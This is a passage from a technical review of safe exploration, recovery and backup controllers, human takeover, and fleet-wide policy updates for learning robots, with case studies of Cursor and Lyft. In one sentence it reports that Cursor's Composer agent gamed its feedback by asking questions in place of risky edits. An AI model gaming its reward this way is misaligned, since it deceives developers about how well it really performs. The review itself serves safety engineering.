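where k(x, x) is the variance before any trials, k(x) measures how similar x is to each earlier trial, K measures how similar those trials are to one another, and σ_w² is the measurement noise. The formula contains the settings that the robot has tried but not the results. Unless engineers refit the model's constants, a fall at a familiar speed makes the prediction for that speed more certain, however surprising the fall was.

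In theory, some of the methods never take back a judgement that something is safe. The formal version of S.S. Explorer can lower its upper estimate of the danger at a place as measurements arrive, but it can't raise it. The theory behind SOOPER keeps only models that fit the data from every episode so far. Both rules make sense in an unchanging world, where more data can only narrow the range of possibilities. After the knee fails, however, there may be no single model that fits the data from both before and after the failure.

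None of the four algorithms checks for such a change. SOOPER comes closest to coping with one. In its simulated tests, the older policy had trained under different physics from those it met in use, and the costs still stayed within their limits. But the mismatch was there from the start, and the theory requires the real physics to lie within the range that engineers allowed for. If that range included a slow knee, the older policy would have to be safe with a slow knee too. SOOPER also tracks the actual cost, so the older policy would take over after a few stumbles had raised it, but that policy's gait may be what makes the robot fall.

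The other methods mostly rely on assumptions that a novelty could make false. SBSRL assumes that a known limit on the model's error still holds. S.S. Explorer allows for objects that move when the arm pushes them, but assumes that the danger of a given contact stays the same. Roknilamouki and colleagues fix the map of uncertainty before deployment, so after a novelty their frozen policy might follow a boundary that no longer separates safe conditions from dangerous ones.

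A separate alarm could make the robot stop relying on its safe set. Domberg and Schildbach's program, which compares predictions with sensor readings, could serve as the alarm. It can miss changes, though, and it responded only weakly to the socks on the model car's wheels. Discarding the old measurements after an alarm would shrink the safe set to whatever engineers could vouch for in the robot's new condition, which for the inspection robot might be only lying still.

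Some researchers revise the safe set as the robot runs. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, give each state x a safety value h(x), which is positive if the robot can stay safe from there. When the robot senses a new obstacle or unexpected wind, the program recalculates these values. In one version, each update lowers the value of any state where the robot would lose safety even with its best action, and repeated updates remove the dangerous states from the safe set. The experiments included physical ground vehicles and quadcopters.

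Tonkens and colleagues prove that the process eventually arrives at a valid safe set, but until then the robot may be relying on values that are partly wrong. The robot also has to notice the change and know roughly how it affects its movement. The standard calculation usually becomes impractical at about six state variables. Their faster version updates only part of the map, but a walking robot has several times that many variables.

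Another idea is to anticipate the change. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* predicts the coming conditions and derives new limits from the prediction. This might work for a motor that heats up for an hour before it fails, but not for one that fails without warning. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* also considers keeping the agent out of regions where it could not adapt safely. For example, the inspection robot might keep off the stairs because a knee failure there would leave it no time to find a new gait.

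### The price of caution

Caution makes learning slower and can stop it altogether. In the ground robot's 80 grid runs, S.S. Explorer visited an average of 1,747 states per run, although even crossing the grid between opposite corners takes only 160 moves. Part of the difference came from sliding and detours around unsafe areas, and the rest came from gathering evidence.

In a larger test with continuous movement, S.S. Explorer reached the goal in 70% of runs and entered an unsafe area in 7%. In the remaining 23%, it did neither, mostly because it could not find any new place that it classified as safe. Shinde and colleagues then tried a version that reduces β by 1% each time the robot gets stuck, down to a minimum of 1.45. This version reached the goal in 88% of runs and entered an unsafe area in 10%. At a β of 1.45, a place right at the limit has about a 7% chance of being unsafe, compared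 with 2.3% at a β of 2.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to a robot that gets stuck. The inspection robot can wait for a mechanic, so its operators should keep β high. A lower β might be justified for a rover on another planet. But a rule that automatically allows more danger whenever progress stops would be hard to justify for a robot working near people.

Some safe behaviour may stay out of reach however long the robot explores. Vignola and colleagues prove that SBSRL gets close to the best policy, but only among those it can reach from the starting policies through a continuous series of safe ones. Suppose the damaged robot could limp slowly on four legs or hop safely on three, but would fall with any gait in between. Small, safe changes to its limp would never lead to the hop. To learn the hop, it would need a separate demonstration or a policy trained in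 a simulator.

Slow adaptation can also be dangerous. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that safety violations may occur when the environment changes faster than the agent can adapt. If the knee weakens a little every minute and the robot needs ten minutes of careful trials to approve a gentler gait, its evidence will be out of date by the time it finishes. The robot would do better to stop walking while it can still lie down.

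## Irreversible mistakes, backup controllers and asking for help

A robot with a failing knee can lie down only while it still has enough control of its legs, and once it is falling it has lost that option. A limit on average harm treats this loss like any other large harm, so some researchers have studied irreversible mistakes separately. Their results show that when some mistakes are permanent, an agent cannot learn safely by trial and error alone and also needs prior knowledge, a backup controller, or a person to ask.

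### Keeping a way back

Most guarantees for exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, which means that from any state some policy can take the agent to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel object in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot get back into the air on its own. They propose limiting exploration to policies that leave the agent able to return.

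In their definition, somebody recalls the agent at a random time T, when it is in state s_T. An exploring policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r such that

P(π_r brings the agent home from s_T) ≥ δ

The probability is an average over all the models of the environment that the agent considers possible. With δ = 0.99, a helicopter learning to fly could land safely at least 99% of the times it is recalled.

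The same return policy has to work for every model. Suppose the inspection robot can enter a basement with two exits but does not know which one ends in a sheer drop. There is a way back in either case, but the robot cannot rely on finding it. Moldovan and Abbeel also show that labelling individual states and actions as safe is not enough. In one of their examples, two policies begin with the same action in the same state. One can return with a probability of 0.8, while the other always ends in a trap because of its next action.

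Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. Their algorithm averages the plausible models and subtracts a penalty where they disagree. For example, suppose that two equally plausible models put the probability that a step leads to firm ground, not a trap, at 0.9 and 0.5. The average is 0.7 and the penalty is 0.2, so the algorithm plans as if the probability were 0.5. The stricter condition rules out some safe policies but admits no unsafe ones if the agent's beliefs are sound. In simulations that included Martian terrain, the method explored better than ordinary algorithms. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents a method that expands a safe set and gives similar guarantees with less computation.

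A fault can leave a robot unable to return even if it hasn't moved. For example, a robot at the far end of the plant can normally walk back to its charging station, but it may be stranded if a knee fails. To stay δ-safe, the robot would have to allow for the possibility of such a fault before it happened and avoid places from which it could not limp back.

### Agents that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a common goal for learning agents is incompatible with safety in a dangerous world. The goal is strong asymptotic optimality. An agent has this property if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate,

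V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 with probability 1

Here hₜ is the history so far, V^π is the value of the agent's policy from that point, and V* is the best value still achievable. Values run from 0 to 1, where 1 means receiving the maximum reward forever.

The theorem makes one assumption about the agent's actual environment, which is that no course of action has a value that approaches 1. This assumption is called No Heaven. Under these conditions, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent no longer has recurring, recognisable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability ε. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself. A slightly weaker result holds for agents whose shortfall approaches zero only on average over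 time.

The proof shows that such an agent must try everything, again and again. Suppose that a robot could jump off a platform. Now imagine an environment exactly like the real one, except that after the hundredth jump the robot receives the maximum reward forever. If the robot stopped after 99 jumps, it would never find out which of the two environments it was in. In the imaginary one it would be passing up the best possible reward for the rest of time, so it would not be asymptotically optimal there. It therefore has to make the hundredth jump, and the same argument applies to every later jump. If each jump has at least a probability ε of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving n jumps is at most

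(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, the chance of surviving 1,000 jumps is about 1 in 23,000.

The result is striking because asymptotic optimality is such a weak requirement. It compares the agent only with the best it could do from its present position, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal. But the theorem covers agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, while engineers build assumptions into a robot that exclude nearly all of them. It therefore does not show that ordinary robots are bound to be destroyed. The theorem also sets no limit on how long destruction takes, and a robot may be scrapped long before then. An agent can avoid the danger if it stops exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable when further exploration is not worth the risk.

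Designers can also forbid certain experiments. Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* that a deployed system should never explore extremely harmful acts, however valuable they might turn out to be. He argues that this ban sacrifices little because such acts are very unlikely to be the best ones. The ban would keep the robot off the platform, but it is harder to apply to the knee. An ordinary step can be harmless or disastrous depending on the joint's condition, and forbidding every step with any risk would forbid walking. Barrington suggests treating small expected harms as zero, but lowering the cutoff as the agent takes more risks, so that it cannot split a forbidden risk into many permitted ones.

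### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also describe an agent, Mentee, that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. But Mentee is an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment, so they could test only an approximation in a simple simulated world.

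Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give a more practical algorithm. At each step t, the agent observes an input xₜ and either chooses an action yₜ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the probability of avoiding it throughout is the product of the payoffs. The regret is the difference between the mentor's product and the agent's:

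R_T = Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, π^m(xₜ)) − Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

where π^m is the mentor's policy. The agent never sees the payoffs, since in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was.

The agent needs some way to apply an answer to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

|μₜ(x, π^m(x)) − μₜ(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

This means if two inputs x and x′ are close, the mentor's action for one is almost as safe in the other. The constant L limits how quickly the danger can grow with the distance between them.

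This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls to zero, the regret approaches 1 in the worst case. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. For example, suppose that L = 1, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range has 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps must guess in at least 9,000 sections. With two possible actions, it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. The average wrong guess in their construction has only a 0.0025% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent's chance of avoiding one over the million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

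The agent can do much better if it knows a limited set of policies to which the mentor's must belong. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random now and then, and lowers the weights of candidates that would have acted differently. To act, it usually picks a candidate at random according to the weights. It then looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor has already taken the action that this candidate proposes. If even the closest one is too far away, it asks. With two possible actions, the expected regret is at most of order

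(dL/σ) T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T

and the expected number of questions is at most of order

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) [(d/σ) log T + Dⁿ]

where n is how many numbers describe the input, d measures how varied the possible mentor policies are, and D is the largest distance between inputs. The factor σ is smaller if the inputs can bunch together more. Both the regret and the share of steps with a question approach zero as T grows, but they can do so very slowly. The table leaves out the constants and logarithms and shows only how the bounds change with n over a million steps.

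| Numbers describing the input | Factor in the bound on regret | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 37% |
| 24 | 0.75 | 87% |

By the same rough estimate, a walking robot described by its 24 joint angles and speeds would need to take 10⁹⁸ steps before the theorem guaranteed that it asked for help on at most 10% of them. These are upper bounds, and a good description of the situation might need far fewer numbers, but the theorem guarantees little for a walking robot.

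For the robot to ask for help when its knee is failing, its input has to include a measurement that the fault affects. If the input contains only the robot's position in the plant, a corridor it knows well looks just as familiar after the fault, so it does not ask. If the input also includes the lag between commanded and actual knee speed, the robot's situation after the fault is very different from every earlier example, so it asks.

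The guarantee also doesn't protect against the mentor's mistakes. The Waymo car that passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer had no regret by this measure, because it did what its mentor told it to do. Plaut and colleagues recommend avoiding applications that lack a mentor who is almost always safe.

Another limitation for robots is that the formula evaluates the mentor on the inputs that the agent encountered, so an agent that walks to the edge of a staircase and then asks for help is not penalized for having gone there. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can achieve low regret with few questions when actions have lasting consequences and the agent has only one life.

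### Learned return and recovery policies

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train two policies together. The forward policy does the task, and the reset policy returns the robot to its starting condition. Before each action a, the reset policy's value function estimates how well a reset would go afterwards. The forward policy may act only if

Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

Otherwise the robot skips the action and the reset policy takes over. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, Q_reset is roughly the probability that the reset will succeed.

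In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without adding to the steps needed to solve the task. A simulated arm that pushed a puck eventually earned the same reward as with ordinary training, with half as many manual resets. A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many. The program called for a manual reset only after the reset policy had failed a set number of times. In the puck task, allowing four attempts instead of one cut manual resets by a further factor of 2.5 but lowered the reward by up to a quarter.

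Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the method learns to avoid a dangerous state only after the robot has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. They also count all manual resets as equally bad, though breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block off a table. They tested the method only in simulation.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, move the first bad experiences to a controlled setting. Before the robot starts learning its task, people collect examples of safety violations, for instance by steering it towards obstacles. A network learns from these to predict the risk

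Q_risk(sₜ, aₜ) = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) γ_risk E[Q_risk(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)]

where cₜ is 1 if the state violates a limit and 0 otherwise, and γ_risk makes distant violations count for less. When the predicted risk of the task policy's next action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy trained to reduce the risk acts instead.

The method was tested in six simulated tasks and on a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching any obstacles. On the physical robot, the method's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method, over three runs. In simulation, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results on a task where the robot had to pull out a block without toppling the others.

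The task policy also has to learn that its risky proposals don't help it complete the task. If it proposes a fast swing and the recovery policy holds the arm back, the program records the swing as the action and what happened when the arm was held back as the result. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task. But these records don't show what would have happened if the risky proposals had been carried out, so engineers should not assume that the trained task policy is safe to run without the recovery policy.

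In most of the tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the robot could call a human supervisor at that point. It also means that the method often detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation, and a supervisor would need enough time to do better. The method has no formal guarantee, and after a novelty both the risk estimates and the recovery policy still reflect the robot as it was before the change.

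### Switching to a verified controller

Engineers can instead write a simple backup controller and prove that it works. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the Simplex architecture, which has two controllers. The high-performance controller may be complex and adaptive, and needs no safety guarantee. The other keeps the machine stable and safe, though it may perform less well. A decision module monitors the machine's state and the proposed actions, and switches to the safe controller when it detects danger. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, since the learned controller can propose any action but controls the machine only while the monitor permits it.

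For the inspection robot, the backup could be a routine that folds the legs and lowers the body to the floor. The monitor has to switch early enough for this to work. Suppose that the body is tilted by an angle θ and is tipping at a steady rate ω, that the routine needs a time t_b to stop the tipping, and that the robot cannot recover beyond θ_max. The learned policy may keep control only while

θ + ω t_b ≤ θ_max

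With invented figures of θ_max = 25° and ω = 20° per second, a monitor can wait until the tilt reaches 21° if the leg is healthy and the routine takes 0.2 seconds. If the knee moves at a third of its normal speed and the routine takes 0.6 seconds, the monitor must switch at 13°. A monitor that assumes a healthy knee would still wait until 21°, the tilt would reach 33°, and the robot would fall. The engineers' proof would be correct only for a robot with a healthy knee.

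Engineers could set the limit at 13° from the start to allow for the slow knee. This would interrupt a healthy robot more often and cover only the faults they thought of. The monitor could instead measure the knee's response and adjust t_b as the robot walks, but then the system's safety would depend on that measurement. A backup that uses the bad leg as little as possible would be better than either.

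Another drawback of the original design is that the backup stays in control forever once it takes over, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. This suits the inspection robot but not the stranded rover. Their design retrains the neural controller while the system is running and can return control to it. They applied it to a rover crossing an obstacle field and to an artificial pancreas.

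A complicated backup is hard to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes designs that rely on a thoroughly verified backup and monitor from designs whose backup does not need such verification. In the second kind, the system keeps the last safe trajectory it computed and can revert to it at any time. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. The checks still have to predict how the machine will respond, so a slow knee could make their predictions wrong too.

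### Human takeover

A person can step in as the backup, and the robot can learn from the intervention. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) presents Expert Intervention Learning, in which an expert watches a car drive itself and takes the controls when it is about to leave the track. The learner treats a takeover as a sign that its current situation is bad, and the expert's driving afterward as a nearly optimal way back. When the expert does nothing, the learner treats its own driving as good enough. The algorithm encodes these three signals as constraints on the learner's value function.

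In Spencer and colleagues' method, the expert watches the learner and chooses when to take over. A car learned to avoid collisions this way from about one minute of expert control, not counting the time the expert spent watching. With an earlier method, DAGGER, the expert must give the correct action in every state the learner visits, while the learner keeps control. Experts find this demanding, and they respond late and overcorrect because they do not feel the effect of their own commands. Letting experts choose when to take over reduces the need for constant alertness but does not remove it.

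The absence of a takeover is weak evidence of good driving, though. If the expert looks away for a minute, the learner counts everything it did in that minute as good enough. A late takeover has a similar effect. If the expert needs one second to react and the car receives 50 commands a second, the learner marks 50 bad steps as acceptable. A more cautious method could discard the data from the last second or two before each takeover.

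Some failures are too fast for a person to prevent. A robot whose centre of mass is half a metre above its feet, tipping freely like a pole, goes from a tilt of 5° to 45° in about two thirds of a second. A remote operator who needs a second to notice and respond cannot stop the fall, even over a perfect connection. An automatic controller has to handle it, and once the robot is lying still, the person can decide what it should do next.

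A supervisor's attention is more likely to lapse during long quiet periods. If a robot needs rescuing once a month, its supervisor may watch for 160 working hours and then have to act immediately. Even someone with every reason to pay attention can miss a step in an emergency, as Michael Adams apparently did in the X-15.

It is therefore better for the robot to stop and ask before the situation becomes urgent. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have built a robot that does this, according to idw's *"Self-reflective" robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), a university press release from November. The robot's policy takes camera images and verbal instructions and also assesses whether the robot can do its task. If it is unsure, the robot stops, and a person guides it through the unfamiliar movement. The researchers then retrain it specifically on these situations, which they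 say reduces the training needed by up to 20%. The new data go into an adapter, a separate add-on to the network, so that learning one movement does not overwrite another.

This puts Plaut and colleagues' idea into practice, although the press release mentions no guarantee. It also gives no figures for how often the robot was confident but wrong, and so would not ask for help. Stopping is safe for an arm at a table, but the inspection robot might be mid-step with its weight on the bad leg, so it would have to lie down before asking.

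Asking for help also affects how many people a fleet needs. Suppose that each robot works for an average of an hour before it needs help, that an operator takes an average of three minutes to help it, and that both times vary at random. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two minutes if one operator looks after ten robots, and about 28 minutes if the operator looks after thirty. Help may take longer than three minutes when a robot meets something new, because the operator may first have to work out what has gone wrong.

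The formula assumes that robots get into trouble independently, but something new can affect many of them at once. If a flood confuses all ten robots at the same time, the last one waits 27 minutes for help even if the operator never pauses. The San Francisco blackout likewise stalled many of Waymo's cars at once. A company that staffs for the average number of requests will have too few operators when conditions change for the whole fleet.

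## Testing and approving updates, and what the law requires

Fleet operators also have to decide where learning takes place. Each machine can learn for itself, or all of them can send their recordings to engineers, who train one shared policy, test it and install it across the fleet. Training a shared policy is slower, but it lets people check a change before it controls any machine in the fleet.

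### Separate learners and shared updates

Suppose 100 inspection robots encounter a new floor coating that is slippery when wet, and learning to walk on it takes about 40 falls. The fleet falls 4,000 times if each robot learns separately, but if the robots pool their recordings, the first 40 falls supply enough data for all of them. The robots keep falling while engineers train and test the new policy, but at 20 falls a day across the fleet, a week of testing adds only 140 falls.

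Pooling does little for a fault that only one robot has, such as a worn knee. That robot has to learn to handle the fault on its own or wait to be repaired.

A bad shared update can also reach every machine within days, whereas a robot that learns something dangerous on its own endangers only the people near it. Waymo's faulty release of August 2025 reached most of its cars.

Shared updates also let investigators look up which version was running when an accident happened, as Waymo's engineers could. A robot that learns separately would have to save copies of its policy as it changes. A network with a million weights takes up about 4 megabytes, so saving a copy every minute over an eight-hour shift needs only about 2 gigabytes. The bigger problem is that nobody had tested the policy that was running when the accident happened, and no other robot has the same one.

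A shared network that adapts to each robot's recent history, as Kumar and colleagues' RMA does, avoids part of this problem. Its weights are the same in every robot, so engineers can test its responses to many histories before release. But the version number alone is not enough to explain what a particular robot did, so the robot also has to record the history the network was responding to.

### Checking a candidate update

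Zhou and colleagues distinguish between accepting an update and releasing it. Once developers accept an update, later versions build on it. Releasing it means separately permitting it to run on a physical machine under stated conditions. For example, developers might accept a new gait as a basis for further training but release it only for flat floors.

Running a candidate update on stored cases takes fewer resources than any other check. Engineers first see whether the candidate runs, then whether it handles the failures that prompted the update, and then whether it still handles the cases that earlier versions got right. Some robot systems reject any update that breaks a task the robot could already do. Test results become less reliable as engineers reuse the same stored cases. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a candidate that is no better than the old version, and engineers try 20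 such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Zhou and colleagues therefore call for fresh test data or a statistical correction when developers reuse tests.

Engineers can next run the candidate on working robots without acting on its output, which is often called shadow mode. The old policy controls the robot while the candidate receives the same sensor readings, and a program records where the candidate would have acted differently. This suits single decisions, such as whether to stop for a bus. It is much less informative about walking, because the robot never takes the steps the candidate chooses. Shadow mode can show that a new gait would have put less weight on the bad leg, but not whether the robot would have stayed upright.

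Operators can find that out only by letting the candidate control a machine. Releasing it to a few robots first limits the damage. Suppose that 5 of the 100 robots receive the update and each makes 20 runs a day. If the new policy fails in 1% of runs, the operators have a 63% chance of seeing a failure on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. But if it causes a serious accident once in 10,000 runs, they would need about 300 days to have a 95% chance of seeing one. After release to all 100 robots, such an accident would happen every five days on average. A staged release therefore catches common faults quickly but can miss rare ones, which may be the most serious.

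If a release goes wrong, the operators can roll it back by reinstalling the previous version. This works well when the update itself caused the fault, but Zhou and colleagues point out that restoring an earlier policy cannot reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction. Rollback also takes time, and a robot shouldn't change policies in the middle of a step. An automatic switch to a default policy is faster. Hamadanian and colleagues found such switches quite effective in computer systems, provided that engineers designed them with knowledge of how the particular system behaves.

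### Cursor Tab

The code editor Cursor has one of the fastest cycles of shared updates in commercial use. Its Tab model suggests what a programmer might do next, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

The basic idea of the reward is simple, although the one in use also takes account of a suggestion's length and other details. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

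0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

Training follows the policy gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights θ to increase the average reward J:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · R(s, a) ]

This method is on-policy, so it cannot reuse data from earlier versions, and Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take another training step. Installing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At the average rate, 25 to 33 million requests arrive in that time, so a bad version could affect many users even if it lasted only one cycle.

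The model this process produced made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests was the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came almost entirely from showing users fewer suggestions that they would have rejected.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor calculates new weights from users' responses, runs the updated model through its test suites, and releases it only if there are no significant regressions. Cursor also runs A/B tests, giving different users different versions during the same period. In these tests, Composer's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often, and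 users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Detecting such small differences takes a lot of data. If half of all edits normally stay in the code, a test with the usual error rates would need roughly 31,000 edits in each group to detect an improvement of 2.28%. At 2,000 runs a day, the 100 inspection robots would need about a month for an equally precise comparison, while Cursor can release several versions of Composer in a day. Engineers discovered only through monitoring, and not through the advance tests, that Composer had begun to game its feedback by asking questions instead of making risky edits.

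### Lyft's driver matching

The ride-hailing company Lyft went further and let its matching program learn continuously. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, call it the first documented ride-hailing system of its kind to learn and improve in real time. Every few seconds, the program collects the waiting riders and free drivers and chooses the set of matches with the highest total weight. The weight of a match is

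w = r + (1 − p)(γᵈ V(s′) − V(s))

where r is the expected fare, p the chance that the trip will be cancelled, d its duration and γ a discount factor. V(s) estimates how much a free driver at a given place and time can expect to earn from then on, and s′ is the driver's situation after the trip.

Suppose the value V of a driver's current position is $30, with no discounting or cancellations. A trip that pays $18 and ends in a quiet suburb, where V is $20, has a weight of $18 + $20 − $30 = $8. A trip that pays $15 but ends downtown, where V is $28, has a weight of $15 + $28 − $30 = $13, so the program ranks it higher.

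In its simplest form, learning means adjusting V after each match:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γᵈ V(s′) − V(s))

where α sets the speed of learning. If drivers near the airport earn more than expected, the estimate for the airport rises and the program starts sending drivers there. Over New Year in Miami, when drivers were scarce, the estimates rose above those of the previous week and later came down again.

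Lyft let learning affect only the weights, not the rule that each driver gets at most one rider. Its engineers also calculated V from a sum of simple factors, such as location and time of day, because they considered a deep neural network too opaque for such an important part of the business.

#### Alternating the old and new policies

Lyft could not test the learning program by giving it to only half of its users. If the program moved drivers to better places, the other half would benefit too, because all users share the same drivers. The comparison would understate the program's effect. Delivery robots that share corridors would pose the same problem, since a robot running the new policy that blocks a doorway also delays robots running the old one.

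Lyft instead switched the whole market back and forth between the old and new programs for a month in 2021, a design called a switchback experiment. In a simplified version with one-hour blocks, a random draw decides which program runs in the first hour, and the other runs in the second. A week later the order reverses, so each program runs once in each of those two hours of the week. Lyft ran this process independently in each region and discarded the data from just before and just after each switch.

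The new program needed time to take effect, because it could move drivers only by giving them trips that riders had requested. Most measurements took two or three hours to settle, so the blocks had to be longer than four hours. Longer blocks made each comparison take longer, because a week contains 168 one-hour blocks but only 42 four-hour ones.

With the new program, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%. Rider cancellations fell by 3% and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the additional revenue at more than $30 million a year and introduced the program in all its markets later in 2021.

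These results support the learning method, not any particular set of values it produced. The program kept changing during and after the experiment, so nobody approved each update the way Cursor's engineers approve a version of Composer. Testing the learning method instead of each policy is probably the only practical option when updates come every few seconds. But it relies on the method behaving in future conditions as it did during the test, and an average over a month can hide a few very bad hours.

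### Why a bad suggestion is cheaper than a bad movement

Behdin and colleagues present Cursor and Lyft as evidence that deployed agents should keep learning. The two companies show that frequent updates can work on a large scale, but in both cases most mistakes do little harm. When Cursor makes a bad suggestion, the programmer ignores it, the model receives a penalty of 0.25, and the file stays unchanged. A bad match at Lyft makes somebody wait for a car. Azagirre and colleagues themselves observe that online reinforcement learning is mostly limited to games, simulations and fairly low-risk applications.

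A robot moves without anyone accepting the movement first, and that movement can break a joint or injure someone. The robot may not get a clear signal about what went wrong, whereas Cursor learns within moments whether a user accepted a suggestion. Physical trials are also scarce. At 2,000 runs a day, the 100 inspection robots would need about 34 years to match the number of requests Cursor Tab receives in an hour and a half.

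Simulation can't easily make up for this either. Jackson and colleagues say that a faithful simulator is much harder to build in fields such as robotics than in coding, where a program can reproduce the computer almost exactly. In coding, they find the user harder to simulate than the computer, which is one reason Cursor learns from real users.

A tool that only suggests code can still do harm, because an accepted suggestion can contain a security hole that nobody notices for months. An agent that runs commands, as Composer does, can also delete files without the user pressing Tab to accept the change. Developers of such agents therefore have more reason than makers of suggestion tools to test each version before release.

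### Whether safety evidence survives an update

Lyft's experiment and Cursor's tests measured performance. A robot's developers also need to know whether evidence that one version is safe still applies to the next. Zhou and colleagues conclude that researchers have mostly shown that separate components are safe, and have little evidence that safety lasts through repeated updates, particularly when the robot also revises the procedure that produces and selects those updates.

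A robot's components depend on one another. If engineers retrain the network that interprets camera images, an unchanged warning system that uses its output may stop recognising danger. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend testing the policy, sensors, monitor and backup controller together. They also want logs to record both what the policy proposed and what the robot did, because a safety filter can hide a worsening policy by correcting it more and more often.

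Preserving a robot's skills doesn't necessarily preserve its safety. Zhou and colleagues cite simulations from 2026 in which methods that reduced forgetting did not reliably maintain safe behaviour, and in which stronger penalties for unsafe behaviour could reduce success at the task. An inspection robot might still climb stairs after an update but avoid people on them less reliably.

Small risks also accumulate over many updates. If Vₖ is a safety violation in round k, and developers have shown that its probability is at most δₖ, the probability of any violation in K rounds is at most the sum of these limits:

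P(V₁ or V₂ or … or V_K) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

If the risk limit is 1 in 1,000 per round, weekly updates bring the total for a year to 5.2%. Updating every two hours, as Cursor does, means 4,380 rounds a year and a total of 4.38, which places no limit on the risk because a probability can't exceed 1. To keep the yearly total below 5% at that rate, developers would have to show that each round's risk was below about 1 in 88,000. The true risk might be much lower than these limits, but the tests would not have shown that.

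Testing everything again after each update would be safest in theory, but on a physical robot it can take more trials than the developers can run, and those trials can themselves cause harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest working out which assumptions an update has undermined and retesting only those. In one system they describe, the robot suspends any rule that depends on a revised estimate of its own body until it has checked the rule again. After a knee failure, such a robot would stop relying on anything it had learned about stairs but could keep its map of the plant. This seems a sensible compromise, although it depends on knowing which evidence the change affects.

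Developers can more easily record a learning system's purpose than test every version of the system. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers maintain a document stating which feedback the system learns from, how they measure its performance, why they chose its rewards and possible actions, and when they must revise the document. Outside auditors could examine it, and people harmed by the system could use it in court. The proposal suits systems like Lyft's, where the learned values change constantly but the aim stays the same. Investigators could not use the document to find out what a particular robot had learned by the time of an accident, so the robot would still need to save its policies.

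### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning after they are sold, within limits. Article 15(4) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. An example is a hiring program that learns from its own past selections.

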